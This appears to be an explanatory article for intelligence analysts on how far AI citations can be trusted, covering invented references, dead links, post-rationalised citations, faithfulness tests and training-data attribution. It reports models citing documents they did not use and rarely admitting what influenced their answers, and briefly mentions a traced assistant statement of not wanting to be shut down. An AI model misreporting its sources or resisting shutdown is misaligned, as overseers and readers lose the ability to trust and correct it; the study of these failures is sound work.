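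Only 51 per cent of the references were correct in every detail. Of the individual details the researchers checked, such as the year, journal and page numbers, 84 per cent were correct, 10 per cent were missing, fewer than 2 per cent were fabricated, and 1 per cent came from a different real paper. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers supplied the titles of real papers, so it doesn't show how often a model with search would invent a whole work.

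The models got 93 per cent of details right for famous papers, 82 per cent for rarely cited ones and 65 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That may be right, but they also suggest that poor search engine indexing of the newest papers may explain part of the drop. Either way, an analyst should expect more errors in a reference to last month's report than in one to a classic textbook.

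Models with search also cite web addresses that don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten systems. If a link was dead, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of links were dead, and 3 to 13 per cent were dead with no archived copy. The pages with no copy had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and may have missed a few real ones. A version of Gemini that carries out long research tasks had the highest rate of dead links with no archived copy, while the rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5 per cent.

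These errors are fairly easy to reduce. When researchers gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers, the share of links known to be dead fell below 1 per cent. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A working link proves only that a page exists, and the researchers didn't test whether the pages supported the claims.

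*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that earlier research found invented cases in the answers of commercial legal tools, even though the tools used retrieval and their sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

Search probably reduces references to non-existent works. Rao and Callison-Burch cite several systems that invented fewer references once they could consult bibliographic databases, although Xu and colleagues found that switching search on is not always enough. Even with search, a model may still give wrong details, dead links or real documents that don't support the claim. It may also cite a document that it didn't use.

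### How many reach print

Authors and editors can remove false references before publication, so the rates in published work are much lower than in laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues searched 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for titles that don't exist. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some titles unmatched, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of references in three of the four collections, and 1.9 per cent in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law papers. If the trend continued to December, these collections would have gained about 147,000 references to non-existent works in 2025.

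Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones. A reader who checks two or three at random could easily miss the invented ones.

Expert reviewers often miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared the first online versions of biology papers with the published journal articles, and found that 85 per cent of the references to non-existent works were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77 per cent of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

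Invented references also appear outside science. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT, and journalists have since found invented material in other court filings and in government policy reports. Zhao and colleagues think science is probably the best case, because it has good indexes and strong citation habits. Most intelligence reports are classified, so outsiders can't audit them in the same way.

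### Looking the reference up

The first check is to search for the exact title in a library catalogue, a scholarly database or the publisher's list of issues. If a record turns up, the analyst should compare its author, date, volume and page numbers with the model's version. If nothing turns up, they can look through the contents of the cited journal issue. Xu and colleagues did this for a paper cited from a 2021 conference and confirmed that the conference had not published it.

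This check catches most non-existent works and many wrong details, but it also raises false alarms. Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530 as suspicious. Sixteen assistants then searched for these by hand for about a month. Just over half were real works, and another fifth were websites and other non-academic sources. Only 739 were wrong or untraceable. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references were real works with mismatched or irregular details. In 2026, the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS therefore sent references flagged by their automated checks to human reviewers (*CiteAnchor*, 2026).

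False alarms are likely to be even more common in intelligence work. A provincial gazette, a regimental newsletter or a pamphlet in a minority language may exist in only one library and appear in no database. An analyst who can't find such a source should not cite it in an endnote, but also can't report that it doesn't exist.

A false reference can pass the check if other people have already copied it. Xu and colleagues found one paper that Google Scholar listed only because other authors had cited it. It had no text, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. The software that Zhao and colleagues used accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it could have missed cases like this. An analyst should find the document itself.

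### Asking the model about its own reference

Agrawal and colleagues tested a way to check references without a database. They had each model suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then asked it in three separate sessions who had written each one. The model then estimated how much the three lists of authors overlapped. If the lists agreed, the title was probably real, because training on a real paper makes its authors more predictable. If the model named different people each time, it had probably invented the title.

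If one real title and one false title were picked at random, the real one would get the higher score about 88 per cent of the time with GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking ten times whether the paper existed worked about as well for GPT-4, but asking about the authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods gave the best results. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

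The check fails when a false title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it gave the author names from a real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. This would be a serious weakness for official documents, because a model asked who published an invented issue of a government gazette would probably name the government every time. The check also treats some real papers as invented, because a model may know an obscure paper's title without being able to recall who wrote it.

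When asking for references, an analyst can also reduce the number of invented ones by repeating the prompt, or trying it on several models, and keeping only the works that recur. In Naser's tests, 89 per cent of works that appeared in at least two runs of the same prompt on one model were real, as were 96 per cent of works that appeared in the output of at least three models. But the works that recur tend to be famous, so this filter would discard many real documents about an obscure compound.

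Asking a model which references in a list are real is much less reliable. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search switched on. The average accuracy was 38 per cent, worse than random guessing. The best model scored 56 per cent, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

### Reading the document

The analyst still has to open the document, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. For the colonel's article, they should check that it describes the same compound and explicitly calls it a logistics headquarters. They should also check what date that description refers to. If the article says only that the army "maintains supply facilities in the district", the model's claim is more specific than its source.

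Reading the cited document is the only check that reveals when a real document doesn't support the model's answer. It is also the slowest check, and may require a translator or a subscription. It can't show that the colonel was right, but it gives the analyst a document to cite and grade instead of the model's answer.

### The missing contrary sources

A list of accurate references can still mislead if it leaves out opposing work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether models cite such work as often as people do. They took 1,746 conference papers on language processing and removed sentences that contained citations. They gave six models the text around each gap and had each model suggest as many works as the original author had cited, then write a replacement sentence. Another model labelled each original and replacement sentence by whether it used the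 cited work as support, contrasted with it or only mentioned it.

In one case, the human author had cited research showing that language models fail at a certain kind of reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper suggesting that such abilities had emerged in language models.

Across all the papers, 19 per cent of the human sentences were contrasting, compared with 14 per cent of GPT-5.1's and 11 to 17 per cent for the six models. The researchers then tested GPT-5.1 with live web search on a smaller set of about 600 sentences. They chose the set so that a third of the human sentences fell into each category, so the human figures in the table reflect that choice and not a normal rate.

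| Who wrote the sentence | Supporting | Contrasting | Mentioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 33.2% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 39.9% | 10.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with live search | 44.4% | 10.2% | 45.4% |

Search made almost no difference. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract, which might have made clear that the author meant to disagree, didn't help either. Three people who labelled a sample of the sentences found a smaller change in the same direction, with the share of contrasting sentences falling from 26 to 18 per cent.

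The result may not carry over fully to intelligence work. Liu and colleagues counted a sentence as contrasting if it cited a rival method that the citing authors claimed to improve on, which is different from citing evidence that a fact is wrong. They also studied papers from only one field. Still, the tendency is worrying for anyone writing a source summary statement, which should identify which sources contradict each other.

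Suppose five documents call the compound a headquarters, and a local newspaper reports that a school has moved in. An analyst who asks the model for sources on the headquarters may get only those five documents. The analyst would then honestly write that all the available sources agree, and the reader would assume that someone had looked for contrary evidence. The missing newspaper report is also likely to be the most recent source. When the models did cite opposing work, it was on average 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the opposing work that human authors cited.

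The analyst should therefore ask separately for evidence that the compound is something else, and also search without the model. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a direct request for contrary sources solves the problem. Such a request could also produce invented references, so the analyst needs to check the replies just as carefully. If the searches find nothing, the analyst should explain in the summary statement where they looked, so that the reader doesn't mistake a short search for agreement among the sources.

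## Real references the model did not use

A reference can be real and support the model's claim even though the model did not use it to produce the claim. Suppose the analyst gives the model five search results about the walled compound, including an entry from a government gazette. The model answers that the compound is a logistics headquarters and cites the gazette, which does list it as one. The model may have taken the claim from the gazette, or it may have produced the claim from its weights, as it would have with no search results, and then cited the gazette because the entry matched.

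### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between these two cases. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieval.) A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also received the document and the document causally influenced the statement. A citation is post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then cites a document because it seems to fit.

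Their example is a model that has to name the capital of Germany. One document says that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway and cites the same document because the document agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong as well, and a reader who opens the document will notice. But a reader can't tell the faithful citation from the correct but post-rationalised one by reading, because the answer and the citation are the same in both cases.

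Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to attach. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since a document found after the answer was written can't have influenced it. Others give the model the documents first and have it cite them as it writes. Those citations can be faithful, but the design doesn't guarantee it. An agency that buys such a tool should at least ask the vendor whether it retrieves documents before or after writing the answer.

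Researchers test whether a document influenced an answer by changing the documents and asking again. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet, and each now has a test. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or support it with other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

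### Moving a citation with four words

In the planting test, a researcher asks a question, copies a few words from the model's answer into a passage the model did not cite for that answer, and asks again. If the model repeats the answer but now cites the altered passage, it probably chose the citation by matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

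Wallat and colleagues devised the test for Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They added short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" to documents. A phrase like this states no fact, so the model should not cite a document for it. When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document for the original statement in 12 per cent of cases. The rate was 57 per cent for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the new answer didn't repeat the original statement. The 57 per cent figure comes from an experiment designed to provoke post-rationalisation, so it doesn't measure the share of all citations that are post-rationalised.

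A moved citation is evidence only if the model would not have cited the doctored passage anyway. To account for this, Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test with nothing planted and subtracted the result. In their main version, this control rate is zero almost by definition, because removing the four planted words restores the original input. The software always chose the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

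The control matters much more when researchers plant the words in a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. In one set of questions, the model cited the doctored passage somewhere in its answer in 558 of 623 cases, or 90 per cent. With nothing planted, it cited the passage in all 623, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the 90 per cent rate fell to 11 per cent.

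Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on four sets of questions. After accounting for the control, the planted words moved 14.0 per cent of citations on Natural Questions, 9.1 per cent on QAMPARI, 14.8 per cent on HAGRID and 2.9 per cent on RAGTruth. The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which of these differences explains its lower rate. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a rate measured on encyclopaedia articles applies to cables or gazettes.

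These rates are far below the 57 per cent for Command R+. One reason may be that Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to displace the original one. The examples from Wallat and colleagues include statements with two or three citations, where a model could add another. The two teams also used different models and scored the results differently. The missing control probably isn't the reason, since it would be close to zero in the comparable version.

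A model that moves its citation might also be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan had told the model to use only the passages, and after the planting, the doctored passage did contain the words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. It isn't very convincing for the cartoon, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role, but four words could sometimes state most of a short claim.

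The planting test also can't show that an answer came from memory, because the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one. That is still a serious failure for someone describing a source, since the endnote would point to a document that contributed nothing to the answer.

### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to search, rewarding the model when an automatic checker finds that its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also teaches models to cite the passages that contain the correct answers, using three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. The table gives the share of citations that moved to the doctored passage.

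| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved by a statistically significant amount. R-Search did worse than the original model on all four sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was significant. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible.

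The result makes sense because the developers gave an agent the same reward for a right answer whether it cited the right passage or the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty when a citation follows planted words, which would take little compute during training.

Every model in the experiment received the same five passages, and the agents could not search, so the agents might cite more faithfully when they choose their own documents. The agents also had extra training on retrieval data that the original model did not, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the reward.

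### Changing the fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge, in *Cited but Unused*, use a different test to check whether the answer itself depends on the documents. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false value, and ask again. If the model reports the false value, it used the passages. If it still reports the original value, it must have relied on its memory, because that value no longer appears in the input. They discard cases where the model reports neither value, where its answer is ambiguous, or where the value appears in the question.

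For example, they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in every passage. The model still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, however, the model answered 29 June 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The last column shows how many claims made from memory still carried a citation.

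| Model | Weights | Share of claims that came from memory | Claims from memory with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rises with size, perhaps because larger models remember more, but the differences between the three largest models are within the margin of error. The model family matters at least as much as size, since the Llama model's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

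The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights attached a citation to between 89 and 100 per cent of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from context. A citation next to a sentence therefore does not indicate that the sentence came from a document.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 4.6 per cent of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2 per cent when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. For the model with 14 billion weights, the rates were 8.5, 13.3 and 17.6 per cent. Ignoring a passage that dates the Seljuk Empire to 1866 is arguably the right response. The smallest edits are the fairest test, because there is little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off.

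When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the largest Qwen model's answer included that date, the date from the model's memory and a warning that the sources might be wrong. About a quarter of its answers did something like this, while the other models' answers hardly ever did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as claims from context because they include the false date. An analyst would find such a warning very useful, since it separates the document's content from the model's memory.

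Small oversights can distort this kind of test. In the first version, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title of an article about the 2016 Olympics. After they corrected this, the rate for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

The test shows what a model does when a document contradicts its memory, but in ordinary use the two often agree. Suppose the model has learned that the army moved into the compound in 1998, and the gazette gives the same year. If the analyst changes the gazette to 2001 and the model then answers 2001, the gazette can override the model's memory, but the model may still have answered 1998 from memory the first time. The measured rates could therefore be too low for everyday answers.

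The results have other limits. The models are small and open. The test works by changing a value such as a date or quantity, so it can't check a claim without one, such as that a building is a headquarters. It left between 19 and 24 per cent of cases undecided. Most of the evidence comes from one set of short factual questions, and two other sets produced only four and three claims from memory. The test also doesn't identify the training documents behind a claim from memory.

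### Why checking for support misses the problem

Researchers who need to check thousands of citations often use an entailment model, a program that estimates whether a passage implies a sentence. Abbas and colleagues tried one on their claims. Given one claim from memory and one from context, it would give the claim from memory the lower support score about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three other entailment models were not usefully better.

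They explain this by how a post-rationalised citation is produced. A model that has already written "logistics headquarters" looks for a document that supports it, finds the gazette and cites it. The check then tests whether the gazette supports the answer, and it does. A better entailment model would only give the same result with more confidence.

That argument seems right for the gazette, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. The researchers had replaced the original dates, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. For the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, none of the 35 claims from memory had a cited passage that contained the claimed value. The checker still gave these claims a higher average support score than the claims from context. A person comparing the dates would probably have caught every mismatch. So the entailment model was also bad at detecting changed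 numbers, a fault developers could fix.

The same doubt applies to high support scores for commercial products. Rao and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. These figures help a reader decide whether to open a link, but they don't show how often the page contributed to the answer.

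Many papers add to the confusion by using "faithfulness" to mean how well the cited text supports the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) measures citation faithfulness in this sense. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417, compared with 0.758 for the researchers' own system, even though GPT-5.5's answers were more relevant to the questions. A low score suggests that much of the answer came from somewhere other than the cited text, quite possibly memory, but the researchers did not test this by changing the documents.

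### When a warning is worth its cost

A detector that could mark claims from memory without editing any documents would be valuable. Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods. The best ones compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the documents. If a model is nearly certain of "1037" without the documents, a passage that confirms the date will hardly change the probability. The best methods ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from context about 79 per cent of the time.

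These methods mostly detect what the model could recall, rather than what it used. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights could produce 220 of the test values without any documents. When given the edited passages, it answered from memory for only 29 of these and followed the passages for the other 191. Flagging all 220 as coming from memory would therefore have been wrong 87 per cent of the time. Among these claims, the detector's success rate fell to 65 per cent.

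Whether such a detector is still worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let p be its precision, the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory, measured in false alarms. Each correct flag saves c and each false alarm costs 1, so flagging pays if pc is greater than 1 − p. This simplifies to

p > 1/(1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad, c is 1 and the detector needs a precision above 50 per cent. Abbas and colleagues measured a precision of 45 per cent at most. At that level, 45 of every 100 flags would be right and 55 wrong, for a net loss of 10. If missing a claim is three times as bad as flagging one wrongly, the threshold drops to 25 per cent. The 45 right flags then count for 135 against the 55 wrong ones, for a net gain of 80. In their tests at that ratio, however, flagging reduced the weighted total of mistakes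 by 32 per cent on the largest Qwen model, by less than 8 per cent on two others, and not at all on the remaining three.

For a target file, c should be much higher. A false alarm takes up perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time, whereas a missed claim could leave an officer believing that a building's label came from a gazette when it didn't. If c is 20, the threshold is below 5 per cent. Since 8.2 per cent of the claims from the Qwen model with 7 billion weights came from memory, it would be worth flagging every claim, even without a detector. The analyst should check all the citations and use a detector, if there is one, only to decide which to check first.

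### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what triggers a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to begin a citation. If copying the activity at one point makes a citation appear, that point helps cause citations.

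An important early step was matching names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's activity at the second "Uganda" contained a kind of marker that the name had appeared before. Copying only that activity from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both. Many components in the middle and later layers then helped determine whether the model gave a citation. Disrupting one of these components removed over 60 per cent of citations, but no single component could reliably produce a citation.

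The model's activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be decisive if the model cited a document because it had used it. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that produces the citation can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. This would help explain the cartoon, where a few matching words prompted a citation without changing the answer. It would also be a concern for the compound, because any document that names it might prompt a citation, whatever else the document says.

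The finding is limited to one small model and very simple questions. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't be sure how separate the two processes are. Strengthening the relevant components by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening a set of them removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. But on harder questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. It also makes the model more or less likely to cite in general, which is different from making its citations faithful.

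### Evidence from commercial models

Nobody appears to have published a planting or substitution test on a current frontier model. In a related study, *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with live web search. They used 225 facts that had changed after the model was trained, so that an outdated answer would stand out.

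In one case, the model was asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It replied that he was and cited PayPal's own website, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

Luna answered without opening a page in 54 per cent of the cases where it searched. It may still have used the short extracts that search engines return rather than answering from memory, but this means that it often cites a page after seeing only a sentence or two of it. In a follow-up with stored search results and several models, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model had opened and cited a page. If a tool logs its searches, an analyst can easily check whether the model opened the gazette.

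Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. Wallat and colleagues would call such a citation incorrect. Only 2.6 per cent of Luna's graded answers had one. This figure doesn't show how often Luna post-rationalises, because a correct citation that the model attached after writing the answer would have passed.

They also examined how three open models handled a footballer's outdated club when the player's current Wikipedia page was in the input. In two of them, the failures followed a similar pattern, with the new club ranking above the old one in some of the later layers but falling below it just before the model answered. So a document can influence the calculation even when the model ends up answering from memory.

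Models often fail to report what influenced their answers, so asking them cannot replace a test. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven frontier models questions with an answer suggested by the user, then asked each question four times without the suggestion. If a model adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats, the suggestion had evidently influenced it. The models had instructions to name any information their answer depended on, but nine of the eleven acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 per cent, but it also acknowledged 23 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

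These were suggestions from users rather than documents, so models might report their use of a gazette more accurately. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model to report whether its answer depended on a piece of information. It was correct 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent before training, on a measure where guessing scores 50. The researchers still advise people in high-stakes settings to rerun the model without each piece of information instead of trusting its report.

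An analyst can test whether the gazette entry produced the claim about the compound by asking the question several times with the entry and several times without it. The runs without it must also leave out any other document that calls the compound a headquarters. If the model calls it a headquarters only when it has the entry, the entry very probably produced the claim. If it gives the same answer either way, it did not need the gazette, although the entry may still have reinforced the answer. The analyst can also edit a copy of the entry to list the compound as a veterinary school and see which answer the model gives. Both checks require a tool that lets the analyst choose the documents, and many chatbots with built-in search don't allow this.

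### Whether support is enough for the reader

One could object that the officer reading the file doesn't need any of this. The officer wants to know what the compound is, and the gazette lists it as a logistics headquarters. A historian who remembers a date and then finds a book to cite for it has done nothing wrong, and the book is as reliable as it would be if she had read it first.

This is partly right. Directive 206 requires an endnote for a source on which a judgment depends. If the analyst reads the gazette entry, decides it is trustworthy and bases the judgment on it, the gazette needs an endnote, however the model came to cite it. But if the analyst only copies the model's sentence and citation, the judgment depends on the model. If that citation is post-rationalised, the endnote names a document that had no part in the analysis, and the reader can't tell.

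Even an analyst who reads the entry should ask how the model chose it, because a document chosen because it agrees with a claim is weaker evidence than one chosen without knowing its contents. Suppose ten documents describe the compound. If the compound is a headquarters, each document has an 80 per cent chance of describing it as one. If it isn't, each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, perhaps because it repeats an old record. Before reading anything, the analyst thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

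If the analyst opens one document at random and it describes the compound as a headquarters, the probability that the compound is one rises from 50 to 73 per cent (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.3). Suppose instead that the model has already answered "headquarters" from memory and then cites any document that matches. At least one of the ten will almost certainly match if the compound is a headquarters, but the chance of a match is still 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if it is a school. A supporting document found this way therefore raises the probability only to 51 per cent.

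The numbers are invented, and they assume that the documents err independently. The effect would be much smaller if there were only one official register of military sites, because the model would have had nothing to choose from. The effect would also matter less if the analyst read all ten documents, because eight documents that agree are very different evidence from three.

Before citing the gazette as support, the analyst should read the other search results, including those the model left out of its answer. Even then, the gazette and the model may count as only one source, since the gazette may have been in the model's training data.

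## Tracing a claim back to training documents

When a model makes a claim from memory, the analyst has no source passage to check, but the training text behind the claim may still exist in the developer's archive. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training documents influenced a given output. If one of these methods could reliably trace the sentence about the walled compound to the gazette, the analyst could describe and grade the gazette as the origin of the claim.

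### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things that researchers call "attribution". A corroborative attribution identifies a document that supports the claim, while a contributive attribution identifies a training document that helped to produce it. Similarly, when the documents come with the question, a citation is correct if the document supports the claim and faithful if the document helped to produce it.

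We can check support just by comparing the gazette's text with the claim. The result would be the same if another model had made the claim, and the gazette needn't have been in any model's training data. To check cause, we would have to compare the model with a second one trained on the same data without the gazette. Worledge and colleagues suggest asking whether the second model's answer would differ in meaning. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to this answer if a model trained without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would give the same diameter in metres.

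This definition is close to what a reader of an intelligence report wants to know. But if fifty websites had copied the gazette entry, probably no single page would count as a contributor, because the others would be enough to produce the same answer, so it would make sense to test the pages as a group. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the sum of the estimates for single documents does not equal the group's effect.

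Training a large model is so expensive that nobody will retrain one to investigate a single sentence. Attribution methods instead either use the existing model to estimate how training documents affected the sentence, or search the training data for similar text without establishing cause.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate how the penalty on an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more heavily:

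influence of d on a = −∇L(a) · H⁻¹∇L(d)

Here d is the document, a is the answer and L is the penalty used in training. The gradient ∇L(d) has one number for each of the model's weights, which is how fast the penalty on the document would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(a) is the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the importance of changes that would sharply raise the penalty on the training set as a whole. A negative result means the document makes the answer more likely.

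In a model with only two weights, the answer's gradient might be (−2, 1) and the gazette's (−3, 1), and H⁻¹ might multiply the first number of a gradient by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The gazette's influence is then −[(−2 × 0.5 × −3) + (1 × 0.1 × 1)], or −3.1, so the gazette makes the answer more likely. A recipe with the gradient (1, 2) has an influence of 0.8, so it makes the answer slightly less likely.

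For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, and the calculation would also require a gradient for every training document. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated H, which let them study models with up to 52 billion weights. They could still search only a fraction of the training data, and they left some of the models' weights out of the analysis.

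In experiments that traced model outputs to training passages, larger models relied less on shared wording. One test traced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages were unrelated texts that contained words such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

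Two of their findings make it harder to trace the claim about the compound. Influence usually came from many passages rather than a handful, so there may be no single document to name. A passage's influence also fell to nearly zero when it gave the key phrases in the opposite order. An analyst could cite either "The walled compound is a logistics headquarters" or "The army's logistics headquarters is the walled compound" to support the claim, but the first might strongly influence the answer while the second might hardly affect it.

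### Influential passages that don't state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the complete training set of a model with 8 billion weights, which contained 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, calculates a gradient for every passage and adjusts it so that a few unusually large values don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximation of H and scales the result to a standard magnitude, because long passages otherwise tend to score highly whatever their subject. It processes the question and answer the same way and ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match those of the question and answer.

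The calculation takes roughly as much work as another pass through the training data, but the developer only has to do it once. The stored gradients filled 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, gradients for the 3.2 billion documents used to train the open model OLMo-2-32B would fill about 750 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on about 5,400 facts and compared it with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. An automated checker judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the model for one extra step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

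| Measure | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the right answer | 2.11% | 0.83% |

The word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. These were often different passages. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, TrackStar's top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage described a California professor with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a page about a comics podcast for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

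A trace of the claim about the compound could similarly return pages about other walled compounds. That would suggest, but not prove, that the model had generalised from them and had never read about this one. The table implies that for at least a third of the facts, a supporting passage existed but TrackStar left it out of the top ten.

Finding no supporting passage may be a modest warning sign that an answer is wrong. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of the model's answers that had been marked wrong, only 28.5 per cent had supporting passages among the results. Many of the answers with supporting passages were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the answer key had "comedian". In most of the rest, the passages matched only part of the question or answer.

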